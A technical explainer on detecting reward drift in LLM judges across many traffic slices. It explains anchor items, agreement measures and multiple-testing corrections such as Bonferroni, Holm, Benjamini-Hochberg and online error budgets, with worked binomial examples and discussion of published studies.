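# Controlling false alarms when reward drift is tested in many slices

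## Reward drift, slices and the test on each slice

Reward drift is a change over time in how an automated judge's scores relate to human judgement of the same answers. The judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Developers use its scores as the reward in training and as a measure of quality once a product is running. A judge can become more lenient, harsher or less accurate for one kind of question or one group of users while its average score hardly moves. Teams therefore divide their traffic into slices, such as one task type for one user group, and test every slice on a schedule. With enough tests, some will raise false alarms by chance, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem. They have several remedies, but each one that reduces false alarms also makes real degradation easier to miss.

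### How a judge supplies reward

In reinforcement learning, the model in training, usually called the policy, writes answers, and an optimiser shifts it towards those that score well. A program can score answers to arithmetic tasks, but no such program exists for a summary or a piece of advice, so a judge scores those. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) lists recent large models trained with a judge. DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge and grades answers against a written rubric, while Kimi K3's judge ranks candidate answers in a tournament.

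Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, describe one such set-up in detail. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The judge reads two of them at a time and gives each a score. Every answer goes through two comparisons, once in each position, because judges tend to favour whichever answer stands in a particular place. The mean of its two scores becomes the base of its reward *r*. The optimiser then uses only the difference between that reward and the mean reward of the other answers in the group:

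$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_{-i}}{D}$$

Here $\mu_{-i}$ is the mean reward of the other answers, and $D$ is a scale factor based on the spread within the group. A positive $A_i$ makes answers similar to answer $i$ more likely.

Because of the subtraction, if a judge becomes more generous by the same amount to every answer in a group, the change cancels and training goes on as before, though a dashboard or a fixed pass mark would still be wrong. But if the judge starts to rank worse answers above better ones, the error doesn't cancel, and the optimiser pushes the policy the wrong way. A team that trains on judge scores therefore has to monitor the judge's accuracy as well as its leniency.

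### What a steady average can hide

Suppose a judge scores the same stored answers in January and again in June. Humans labelled those answers once, and the labels do not change. The answers fall into two slices of equal size.

| Slice | Mean score, January | Mean score, June | Agreement with humans, January | Agreement with humans, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help, new users | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
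| Summaries, long-standing users | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Both together | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The bottom row shows no sign of drift. In general, the change in the average is the sum of each slice's change times its share of traffic, so changes in opposite directions offset each other. A change in a small slice barely moves the average even when no other slice offsets it. If agreement falls by 0.05 in one of 500 equal slices, overall agreement falls by 0.0001.

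Changes in real judges can produce a pattern close to the one in the invented table. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. On a pool of 220 proposals, Google's Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% interval that includes zero. They then split the pool by human reviewers' scores. The new judge was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the strongest. The split was a supplementary robustness check, not a preregistered test, so the exact sizes deserve some caution. But a gap of more than one standard deviation between the weakest and strongest thirds is hard to attribute to noise.

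Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found the same kind of cancellation in pairwise verdicts. She kept two models' answers to 500 prompts fixed and replaced the judge, GPT-4.1, with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The aggregate score moved by only 0.18 points on a 0–100 scale, but 38.3% of the prompts changed their outcome between win, tie and loss. About half of that is ordinary variation between runs. When she ran GPT-4.1 twice at nearly the same time, with nothing changed and the sampling temperature at zero, 21.2% of outcomes still changed. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the shifts largely cancelled in the average.

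Drift shifts a slice's average, unlike scattered changes of that sort, which are random and largely cancel out within the slice. We can expect slices to drift differently because judges are already more reliable on some slices than on others. In *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judging across languages, one judge's accuracy was 0.835 in Hindi and 0.660 in Swahili. In Swahili, its verdict stayed the same only 48% of the time when the order of the two answers was swapped. A team that pooled Hindi and Swahili users would not know the judge's accuracy for either group.

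Slicing also affects whether a monitor can detect a local problem. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a stream of scored answers in which quality dropped for a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the mild version of the drop at any of the three labelling budgets tested. Separate monitors for each topic did detect it on the same budgets, though not in every run. In this experiment the answers got worse while the judge stayed the same, but pooling dilutes a change in how the judge scores one topic in the same way.

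### A multilingual model that gained on one task and lost on another

The training run by Raj and colleagues shows how far two task types can diverge under a single reward. Their policy is a 30-billion-parameter model that covers English and eight Indic languages. They trained a separate judge on about 263,000 preference judgements, most of them Indic, and then froze it. They trained the policy against this judge for 50 steps, starting from a checkpoint that earlier reinforcement learning had improved on Indic tasks.

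Its score on a grounded Indic instruction-following test rose from 60.00 to 65.06. On XQuAD-Indic, where the model must answer a question with a short span from a supplied passage, its score fell from 50.44 to 19.08. (This score is F1, which rewards overlap with the reference answer.) The drop had already happened by step 20, when the two scores were 63.96 and 17.67. A second configuration, without some extra reward terms for repetition and script, had also improved on the first test and worsened on the second by step 20.

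Neither configuration explicitly rewarded extracting an answer from a passage, but the judge read each answer in full, so it could have marked down a bad extraction. Raj and colleagues suggest that comparisons of helpfulness may favour elaborate answers over short verbatim ones, but they did not measure this. The evidence comes from single training runs, and the benchmark scores have no uncertainty intervals. A loss of 31 points is too large to dismiss for those reasons, but another run might well produce a different figure.

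The policy's performance changed on two tasks while the judge stayed frozen, so this isn't a case of judge drift. Re-scoring old answers with the same judge would have shown no change beyond rerun noise.

The mean of the two scores falls from about 55 to 42, so the average did not hide this loss. Gains and losses do cancel out in another comparison in the same paper, between two sibling models from an earlier stage of training, each with its own mixture of tasks and rewards. Averaged over 33 shared measures, one sibling scored 0.66119 and the other 0.66123. Yet the second was ahead by 26.95 points on grounded Indic instruction following and behind by 13.92 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The averages are this close partly by luck, since leaving out the instruction-following measures puts the second sibling behind by 2.6 points.

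### Three quantities that a team can monitor

The easiest measure to get is the mean reward on live traffic, or on the policy's latest answers during training, because the judge already scores those answers. But it is poor evidence of drift, since training is meant to raise it. Agnihotri and Kapoor could tell whether a rising reward came from better answers or from drift, because they trained on mathematics problems with known answers and logged the true correctness of all 25,600 answers in a run. Their judge did not see the reference answers. Over 100 training steps, the policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a held-out test, while the gap between mean reward and true accuracy stayed between −0.04 and −0.06. The reward therefore followed the quality of the answers, and an alarm based on the reward alone would have been false. A flat mean reward doesn't rule out drift either, since the answers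 may have improved while the judge became harsher.

Anchor items test the judge separately from the policy. They are fixed answers with stored human labels, which the current judge scores again at intervals. Neither the answers nor the labels change, so only a change in the judge can shift the result, apart from the noise that Yorke measured. Li used 200 anchor items and inserted one into the stream after every few live answers. When he replaced one version of the Gemini judge with another, scores on general assistant answers moved by between −0.01 and +0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. A prompt edit that looks harmless can also have the effect of replacing the judge. When Li kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt, the helpfulness score fell by 0.15 and the verbosity score rose slightly.

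A small or unusual anchor set can give a misleading estimate of the size of the drift. In Zhang and Yang's study, the Gemma judge became stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 purpose-built anchor items but by only 0.11 on the wider pool. The mean can also hide a breakdown in scoring. After an update, the Mistral judge in their study gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which a team that looked only at the mean would have mistaken for leniency.

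Anchor items also cannot detect a problem that arises when the judge stays the same but the answers shift towards kinds it scores less accurately. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a second policy only on problems that the starting model mostly failed. Across that run the judge's mean reward was 0.28, but the fraction of correct answers was only 0.17. The same judge, with the same weights and calibration, had scored slightly too low on the full set of problems, but here it scored much too high. If the traffic in a slice shifted towards problems like these, its rewards would stop matching human judgement, but the scores on the anchor items would not change.

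To catch that, a team needs to measure judge-human agreement on audited answers. Each week, people label a fresh random sample of current answers, and the team counts how often the judge's verdict matches theirs. This comes closest to what reward drift means, but it is the most expensive of the three because the labels go stale as the policy changes. If agreement falls and the anchor results moved as well, the judge has probably changed. If the anchor results held steady, a change in the answers is the more likely cause.

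### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which judge and human give the same verdict. Some of those matches would occur even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, takes them out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict. The two measures can tell quite different stories about the same judge. Let judge and human agree on 85% of answers. If each of them passes half of the answers, $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.70. If each passes 90%, $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.17.

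The effect appears readily in published evaluations. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), an evaluation of legal text extraction, reports 78.6% exact agreement on one criterion but a kappa of −0.11, because a single rating accounted for nearly all the cases. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found about 85% raw agreement but a kappa of about 0.48 on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences. Their raw figure excludes items that humans called a tie, so part of the gap probably comes from that exclusion rather than from chance agreement.

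Kappa is awkward for drift monitoring because it can fall when the policy improves. More good answers make the mix of verdicts more lopsided, which raises $p_e$ and lowers kappa even though the judge is no worse than before. Raw agreement can make a bad judge look good. In a slice where 90% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with humans 90% of the time without distinguishing good answers from bad. Neither measure is safe alone, so a team should at least choose one before monitoring starts and track the pass rates alongside it. The running example below uses raw agreement, mainly because a count of matches has a simple probability distribution.

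### The test on one slice

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats monitoring a deployed model as a form of statistical process control. One picks a score (Xie's suggestions include subgroup error rates), estimates how it behaves in a reference period, and raises an alarm when a statistic crosses a threshold set to limit false alarms. The test on each slice follows this pattern.

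For one slice in one week, people mark 200 answers as acceptable or unacceptable, the judge marks the same answers, and the team counts the matches. The judge matched the human label 85% of the time in the reference period, so the *baseline* is 0.85. The *tolerance* is the largest fall below the baseline that the team will ignore. Li, for example, allows his scores to fall 0.05 below their baseline to allow for errors in the baseline itself. The running example sets the tolerance at zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

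The *null hypothesis* is the statement that the slice has not degraded by more than the tolerance, so here it states that agreement is still at least 0.85. Now suppose that 160 of the 200 verdicts match, an observed agreement of 0.80. The *p-value* is the probability of a count this low or lower if agreement were still exactly 0.85:

$$p = P(X \le 160) \approx 0.034, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(200,\ 0.85)$$

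The p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the judge were fine, not the probability that the judge is fine. A small value counts against the null hypothesis.

The team fixes a level in advance, conventionally 0.05, and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is at or below it. With 200 answers, that means an alarm at 161 matches or fewer. If the judge's agreement is still 0.85, the count falls this low in just under 5% of weeks, and each of those alarms is a *false alarm*.

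If agreement really has fallen from 0.85 to 0.80, the chance of 161 matches or fewer is about 0.60. This is the *power* of the test, the probability that a degraded slice raises an alarm. A degraded slice that raises no alarm within the time the team allows is a *missed degradation*. The probability of a miss is 0.40 if the team allows one week, and 0.16 if it allows two weeks and draws a fresh sample in each.

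These figures depend strongly on the tolerance. If the team decides to ignore falls of up to 0.02, the null hypothesis becomes that agreement is at least 0.83, an alarm requires 156 or fewer matches, and the power against a fall to 0.80 decreases from 0.60 to about 0.26. With a tolerance of 0.05, a fall to 0.80 would not count as degradation. Some tolerance is usually sensible, since nobody wants to investigate a fall of half a percentage point, but a team that sets it close to the size of the drop it wants to catch will rarely detect that drop.

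The calculation also assumes that the baseline is known exactly and that the 200 answers are an independent random sample. A baseline estimated from 200 labelled answers has a standard error of about 0.025, half the size of the drop in question. If chance put that estimate at 0.87, a judge whose agreement is still 0.85 would set off an alarm in about 19% of weeks instead of 5%. Li avoids this problem for his anchor items by computing the baseline over the whole anchor set instead of a sample. For audited answers, the only remedy is a longer reference period. Yorke's reruns suggest that this period should also include repeated scoring, because the judge's scores can vary from one run to the next.

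### Five hundred slices, every week

The running example is a service with 50 task types and 10 user groups, which makes 500 slices. Once a week the team runs the test above on every slice, and one such pass is a *round*. Let nothing be wrong anywhere, so that all 500 null hypotheses are true, and let each test have a false alarm probability of 0.05. The expected number of false alarms is

$$500 \times 0.05 = 25 \text{ a week}, \qquad 25 \times 52 = 1{,}300 \text{ a year}.$$

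These expectations hold whether or not the tests are independent, because expected values add either way. The chance of at least one false alarm does depend on independence. If the tests are independent, that chance is $1 - 0.95^{500}$, and the probability of a week without any false alarm is about 7 in a trillion. But all the slices share one judge, so their alarms may cluster, with fewer than average in some weeks and far more in others. The figures also assume a new sample each week, since repeatedly testing the same accumulating data adds more false alarms.

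Real degradation is hard to find among so many false alarms. Suppose 5 of the 500 slices fall from 0.85 to 0.80. At a power of 0.60, the test flags 3 of them and misses 2 in an average week. It also flags about 25 healthy slices, so roughly one alarm in nine is a real problem.

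## Error control within one round: Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

To reduce false alarms, a team can test each slice at a stricter level than 0.05. How strict the level should be depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Even one is disruptive if alarms automatically roll back the judge or halt a training run. But if an alarm only sends someone to read transcripts, a few false ones are tolerable as long as most alarms are real. Statisticians use different error rates for these two situations, and the procedures that control them can flag quite different slices in the same data.

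### Counting false alarms

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, sort the results of a batch of tests into four counts. For the uncorrected week described earlier, with 5 degraded slices out of 500, the counts come to roughly this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy slices | *V* = 25 | *U* = 470 | *m*₀ = 495 |
| Degraded slices | *S* = 3 | *T* = 2 | 5 |
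| Total | *R* = 28 | 472 | *m* = 500 |

*V* is the number of false alarms and *R* the number of all alarms. The team sees only *R*, because it doesn't know which slices are healthy. Four quantities follow from the top row and the first column:

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad E[V], \qquad \text{FDP} = \frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}, \qquad \text{FDR} = E[\text{FDP}]$$

The *familywise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false alarm in a stated family of tests, here the 500 tests of one week. $E[V]$ is the *expected number of false alarms*. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2026) lists it as the per-family error rate. The *false discovery proportion* (FDP) is the share of one week's alarms that are false, and it counts as zero in a week without alarms. In the table it is 25/28, or 0.89. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is what the FDP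 would average over many weeks under the same conditions.

Five invented weeks show how the quantities come apart.

| Week | False alarms | Real alarms | Any false alarm? | FDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | Yes | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3 weeks in 5 | 0.34 |

If these weeks were typical, the FWER would be 0.6, the expected number of false alarms 0.8 and the FDR 0.34. Week 4 has the most false alarms, but week 5 has the highest FDP because its only alarm is false.

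The FDR is always the smallest of the three and $E[V]$ the largest. In any week the FDP is zero if there is no false alarm and at most 1 if there is one, so it never exceeds a variable that equals 1 in weeks with a false alarm and 0 in the others. That variable in turn never exceeds *V*. Taking averages gives

$$\text{FDR} \le \text{FWER} \le E[V].$$

A procedure that keeps $E[V]$ at or below 0.05 therefore keeps all three at or below 0.05. A procedure that controls only the FDR can allow more false alarms, and in exchange it can detect more real degradation.

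Benjamini and Hochberg argue that the FWER is the right target when one wrong rejection would spoil an overall conclusion, as when someone picks a single winner from the treatments that beat a standard. For screening, where each rejection leads to its own follow-up, they prefer the FDR, because the harm comes when too large a share of the leads are false. Most weekly monitoring resembles screening, but an alarm that triggers an automatic rollback is closer to the first case.

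### Bonferroni and the price of avoiding every false alarm

The Bonferroni procedure divides the permitted error rate $\alpha$ by the number of tests *m* and raises an alarm for every slice whose p-value is at or below $\alpha/m$. The proof takes one line. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound or Boole's inequality. A healthy slice has a p-value at or below $\alpha/m$ with probability at most $\alpha/m$, and there are *m*₀ healthy slices, so

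$$\text{FWER} = P\left(\text{some healthy slice has } p_i \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\right) \le m_0 \cdot \frac{\alpha}{m} \le \alpha.$$

This argument doesn't require independent tests, so Bonferroni is valid even for slices that share a judge. It is also valid however many slices have really degraded, a property called strong control. A procedure with weak control controls the FWER only when every null hypothesis is true. The same sum bounds $E[V]$.

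For 500 slices and $\alpha = 0.05$, the Bonferroni level for each test is 0.05/500 = 0.0001. In the running example, an alarm now requires 149 or fewer matches out of 200 instead of 161 or fewer. The chance of detecting a fall from 0.85 to 0.80 drops from 0.60 to about 0.03. If five slices had fallen this far, the team would catch one about every six weeks. The chance of detecting a more serious fall, to 0.70, is still about 0.93.

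A team that can tolerate an occasional false alarm might instead limit $E[V]$. To allow one false alarm a week on average, it would test each slice at 1/500 = 0.002. An alarm then requires 154 or fewer matches, and the power against a fall to 0.80 rises to about 0.17. The rule is simple, and many teams would find "about one false alarm a week" easier to plan for than a probability. But the limit stays the same in weeks when much has gone wrong and the team would accept more false alarms in return for more real ones.

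*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improves on Bonferroni without weakening its guarantee. Bonferroni divides $\alpha$ by 500 even if some slices have plainly degraded and so can't produce a false alarm. Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $\alpha/500$, the second with $\alpha/499$, the third with $\alpha/498$, and so on. It raises an alarm for each slice until a p-value exceeds its threshold, and raises none for that slice or any after it.

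The procedure raises any false alarms with probability at most $\alpha$. By the union bound, all $m_0$ healthy slices have p-values above $\alpha/m_0$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In that case, when the procedure reaches its first healthy slice, it has raised alarms only for degraded ones. At least $m_0$ slices remain, so the current threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The healthy slice's p-value is above this threshold, so the procedure stops with no false alarm.

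Holm's procedure can be substantially more powerful than Bonferroni when many null hypotheses are false. In Holm's example of ten tests, four null hypotheses are true, four are wildly false and two are moderately false. Bonferroni rejects both of the last two with probability 0.439, and Holm's procedure with probability 0.565. In monitoring, though, nearly all slices are healthy in most weeks, so the threshold barely rises. After five alarms it has gone from 0.0001 to 0.000101, and after a hundred it is still only 0.000125. A team might as well use Holm's procedure, since it never raises fewer alarms than Bonferroni and takes hardly more work, but it shouldn't expect many more detections.

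### A drift-detector study with inconsistent results

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measures how the Bonferroni correction affects false alarms in continuous monitoring. The study uses census records with 14 features per person, so it concerns drift in a model's inputs rather than in a judge, but the multiple testing problem is the same. Singh simulated 30 days without drift by drawing each day's batch from the reference data, compared the batches with the reference using five detectors, and counted the days with an alarm. Singh ran each configuration with five random seeds.

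Three of the detectors are significance tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one feature at a time, while maximum mean discrepancy and least-squares density difference compare all features at once. Singh ran all three at a significance level of 0.05 and again at a Bonferroni-corrected level, and claims that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, often to near zero, but made detection worse. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* was accepted by a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and its abstract on the conference's site includes the same claim.

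The paper's appendix does not support this claim. For all three tests and all ten batch sizes, its tables list the same mean and standard deviation for the number of false alarm days with and without the correction. Singh also gives the wrong corrected level for 14 features, about 0.007 instead of 0.05/14, which is about 0.0036. The table of detection rates has no rows for the corrected tests, so it does not support the claimed loss of sensitivity either.

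Even the uncorrected counts look strangely low. A single test at 0.05 should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days out of 30. If the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector raised an alarm whenever any of 14 independent features crossed that level, it should do so on about 15 days. The tables list between 0 and 0.6 days for the three tests, so a correction had almost no false alarms to remove. Perhaps the stricter level never took effect in the runs. In any case, the study is weak evidence about Bonferroni, and the binomial arithmetic above is a better guide to its drawbacks.

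Singh's results on a fourth detector, the population stability index, are more convincing. The index measures the distance between two histograms, and many firms raise an alarm when it passes a fixed cutoff, here 0.2. With 50 records a day it raised a false alarm on all 30 days, with 150 records on about 12 days, and with 200 records on 1.6 days. Small samples differ from the reference by chance, and a fixed cutoff doesn't allow for that. If a team applied one such cutoff to 500 slices of different sizes, most of its false alarms would probably come from the smallest slices.

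### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The procedure of Benjamini and Hochberg, usually shortened to BH, controls the FDR. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and finds the largest rank *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha.$$

Benjamini-Hochberg then raises alarms for the *k* slices with the smallest p-values, or for none if no rank qualifies. The smallest p-value is compared with the same threshold as under Bonferroni, and the threshold grows in proportion to the rank.

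In an example with ten slices and $\alpha = 0.05$, the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.011, 0.018 and 0.028, and the other five are all above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | BH threshold | Procedures that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | Uncorrected, Bonferroni, Holm, BH |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | Uncorrected, Bonferroni, Holm, BH |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Uncorrected, BH |
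| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Uncorrected, BH |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Uncorrected |
| 6–10 | above 0.2 | 0.0100–0.0500 | 0.030–0.050 | None |

Uncorrected testing flags five slices, and BH flags four. Bonferroni flags two because it tests every slice at the 0.005 level. Holm's procedure stops at the third slice, so it also flags two.

BH is called a step-up procedure because it can flag a slice whose p-value exceeds its threshold if a later-ranked p-value meets its own. If the third p-value were 0.016 instead of 0.011, it would exceed its threshold of 0.015. BH would still flag that slice, because the fourth p-value meets its threshold and BH flags every slice up to that rank. Holm's procedure is step-down and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

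The thresholds are easier to understand through an estimate of the FDP. Suppose the team flags every slice with a p-value of at most 0.018. If all ten slices were healthy, that cutoff would produce 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 false alarms on average. The cutoff flags four slices, so the estimated share of false alarms is 0.18/4 = 0.045. Raising the cutoff to 0.028 flags a fifth slice but raises the estimate to 0.28/5 = 0.056, which is above the limit $\alpha$. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their rule picks the cutoff that flags the most slices while keeping this estimate at or below $\alpha$.

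### Why BH controls the FDR

An estimate below 0.05 does not by itself prove that the FDR is below 0.05, because the team picks the cutoff after seeing the data. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof uses induction on the number of tests, but it is shorter to consider one healthy slice at a time.

A false alarm from slice *i* contributes $1/R$ to the FDP, where *R* is the number of alarms that week. BH raises that alarm when $p_i \le \alpha R/m$. Adding up over the healthy slices gives

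$$\text{FDR} = \sum_{i\ \text{healthy}} E\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{p_i \le \alpha R/m\}}{\max(R,1)}\right],$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The difficulty is that *R* depends partly on $p_i$ itself.

To get round this, let $R_i$ be the number of alarms that BH would raise if $p_i$ were zero and all other p-values stayed the same. If slice *i* already raises an alarm, lowering its p-value changes nothing, so $R = R_i$. We can therefore replace *R* with $R_i$ in every term of the sum that isn't zero. $R_i$ depends only on the other slices, and if the tests are independent, knowing it gives no information about $p_i$. A healthy slice has a p-value at or below $\alpha R_i/m$ with probability at most $\alpha R_i/m$. Its expected contribution to the FDR is then at most

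$$\frac{\alpha R_i}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{R_i} = \frac{\alpha}{m}.$$

The threshold has to grow in proportion to the rank so that the number of alarms cancels. With *m*₀ healthy slices among the *m* tested, the false discovery rate is at most $\alpha m_0/m$, which is at most $\alpha$.

Hemerik (2026) proves in the textbook *Multiple Testing* that the FDR of BH is exactly $\alpha m_0/m$ when the healthy slices' p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other and of the other slices' p-values. In the running example that would be 0.0495, but p-values computed from counts are not quite uniform, which makes the FDR a little lower. The slices also share a judge, so their p-values aren't independent. BH still controls the FDR under some forms of positive dependence, and a stricter variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli controls it under any dependence.

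Since $\alpha m_0/m$ is smaller than $\alpha$, BH is stricter than it needs to be. Some methods estimate the share of true null hypotheses from the data and relax the level to match. Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas (2026) improve eleven of these methods in *Tiny but uniform improvements of adaptive BH procedures via compound e-values*, though they concede that the gains are small in practice. Goeman (2026) constructs a procedure that never rejects fewer hypotheses than BH in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*. On one dataset of 4,919 tests, it rejects 1,412 hypotheses where BH rejects 1,340. BH already rejected more than a quarter of the hypotheses in that dataset, so there was room to improve. A service with 99% healthy slices has almost no room, because $\alpha m_0/m$ is 0.0495 when $\alpha$ is 0.05.

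### How much BH gains over Bonferroni

BH's advantage depends heavily on how many slices have degraded. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate it with a trial of a heart-attack treatment in 421 patients, where nine of 15 comparisons had p-values below 0.05. Three of the nine remain significant under Bonferroni and four under BH. The fourth is the reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095). The difference is larger in Hemerik's analysis of property sales, where BH rejects 58 of 279 hypotheses and Holm's procedure rejects 36.

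In Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, BH always had greater power than Bonferroni. With 32 tests and every null hypothesis false, for example, the average power was 0.65 for BH and 0.42 for Bonferroni. But at least a quarter of the null hypotheses were false in every configuration, so these results are of little use for judging a monitor in which 1% of slices have degraded, which is a much harder case.

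Suppose the 500 slices in the running example are independent, and an update lowers the judge's agreement from 0.85 to 0.75 in 100 of them. In one week, Bonferroni detects about 46 of these 100 slices and BH detects about 89. BH detects more because the many small p-values raise its cutoff to nearly 0.01, roughly a hundred times the Bonferroni level.

Now suppose that only five slices have degraded, and that their agreement has fallen to 0.80. Even if these five had the smallest p-values that week, the threshold for the fifth would be only 0.0005. A test at that level has power of about 0.07 against a fall to 0.80. The power under BH would usually be lower, because BH applies the 0.0005 threshold only if five slices have p-values below it. BH therefore helps a lot when an update damages many slices, but very little when a few drift slightly.

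### Hard cases for the FDR

In a week when no slice has degraded, every alarm is false. The FDP is then 1 if there is any alarm and 0 if there is none, and its average is simply the probability of an alarm:

$$\text{FDR} = P(V \ge 1) = \text{FWER}.$$

This helps the team, since with BH at 0.05 and independent slices, at most one healthy week in twenty has any alarm on average. But an FDR of 5% does not mean that a given alarm has a 95% chance of being real. If nothing drifts for a year, the team can expect alarms in up to two or three weeks, and all of them will be false. Benjamini and Hochberg considered controlling the expected FDP given at least one rejection, but found this impossible because that quantity is always 1 when every null hypothesis is true.

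The opposite problem appears when many slices have obviously degraded. For example, an update might break the judge on 10 of the 50 task types, leaving all 100 affected slices with p-values near zero and the other 400 slices healthy. BH flags the 100, which raises the threshold for the other slices to about 0.01. The healthy slices then produce about 3.5 false alarms on average, compared with about 0.03 under Bonferroni. The FDR still stays below 0.05, because only about 3.5 of the 103.5 alarms expected in total are false.

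But the team learned about the broken task types immediately. If it sets those alarms aside, all the alarms it has left to investigate will be false. An FDR guarantee for a whole set of alarms doesn't carry over to a subset that the team picks afterwards. If the team knew from the previous week that those task types were broken, it could leave them out before running BH on fresh samples from the other 400 slices. The first threshold would then be 0.000125, and the broken slices could no longer raise the thresholds for healthy ones.

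Controlling the FDR also does not guarantee a low share of false alarms in any one week, because the FDR is an average over rounds. An FDR of 0.05 could mean that 5% of alarms are false every week, or that every alarm is real for 19 weeks and every alarm is false in the 20th. The average sets only a loose limit on bad weeks, since by Markov's inequality the probability that at least half of a week's alarms are false is at most 0.05/0.5, or 10%.

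Some procedures instead limit the probability that the FDP in an individual batch exceeds a chosen value. This is called *false discovery exceedance* control. Hemerik also describes bounds that hold for all subsets at once. On 4,088 p-values from a study of vitamin B2 production, one such method gives 95% confidence that at least 90 of the 100 smallest p-values belong to false null hypotheses. A user could look at the data, pick another subset and get a bound for it without losing that confidence. For a monitoring team, the subset might be the alarms from a single user group. These bounds don't always add much, and on the property sales data they gave nothing beyond what an ordinary FWER procedure had already found.

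### Fifty-two controlled weeks do not make a controlled year

Both Bonferroni and BH control errors within one family of tests, and so far the family has been one week. A team that applies Bonferroni at 0.05 every week can expect up to 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. That is a huge improvement on the 1,300 from uncorrected testing. But if the weeks are independent and each uses its full 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm during the year is

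$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93.$$

To hold the yearly FWER to 0.05, the team would have to treat all 26,000 tests as one family and run each at a level of about 0.000002. The power against a fall to 0.80 would then be about 0.4% in any week. The team would also have to know in advance how long it would monitor, since the level depends on the total number of tests.

BH has a less obvious version of this problem. Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, define the FDR up to time *t* by adding up the counts from all batches so far:

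$$\text{FDR}(t) = E\left[\frac{V_1 + \dots + V_t}{\max(R_1 + \dots + R_t,\ 1)}\right]$$

One simulation split 3,000 tests into batches of 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05 separately on each batch. The false discovery rate over all batches could be far above 0.05.

The reason is that weeks without alarms count in the weekly average but not in the yearly ratio. In a healthy week, BH usually raises no alarm, so the week's FDP is zero and lowers the weekly average. Those weeks add nothing to the year's false alarms or total alarms. The few healthy weeks with an alarm add false alarms to both counts.

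Suppose one slice degrades badly in one week of the year, BH detects it, and the team repairs it straight away. The other 51 weeks are healthy, and each has a 5% chance of a single false alarm. The FDR is at most 0.05 in every healthy week, but the year brings an average of 2.55 false alarms and only one real one, so the FDR for the year is about 0.64. A service with many real drifts every week would have a lower yearly FDR, because most of its alarms would be real.

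The team could wait and run BH once on all 26,000 p-values, but it would not learn about a January failure until December. Zrnic and colleagues instead run BH on each batch and adjust its level based on the number of alarms in earlier batches, so the error budget carries over between rounds.

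## Alpha-investing: an error budget that alarms replenish

Error budgets that carry over between rounds predate the batch methods of Zrnic and colleagues. *Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) introduced one for tests that arrive one at a time. Each test that raises no alarm uses up part of the budget and each alarm adds to it, so a monitor that keeps finding problems can keep testing.

### Decisions that cannot wait

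*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) describes an online problem as one where hypotheses arrive in a stream and the analyst must decide on each without seeing later data or knowing how many tests will follow. Weekly monitoring fits this description. If a slice has a small p-value in March, the team has to decide then whether to roll back the judge, without April's p-values and possibly without knowing whether the service will run for two years or ten.

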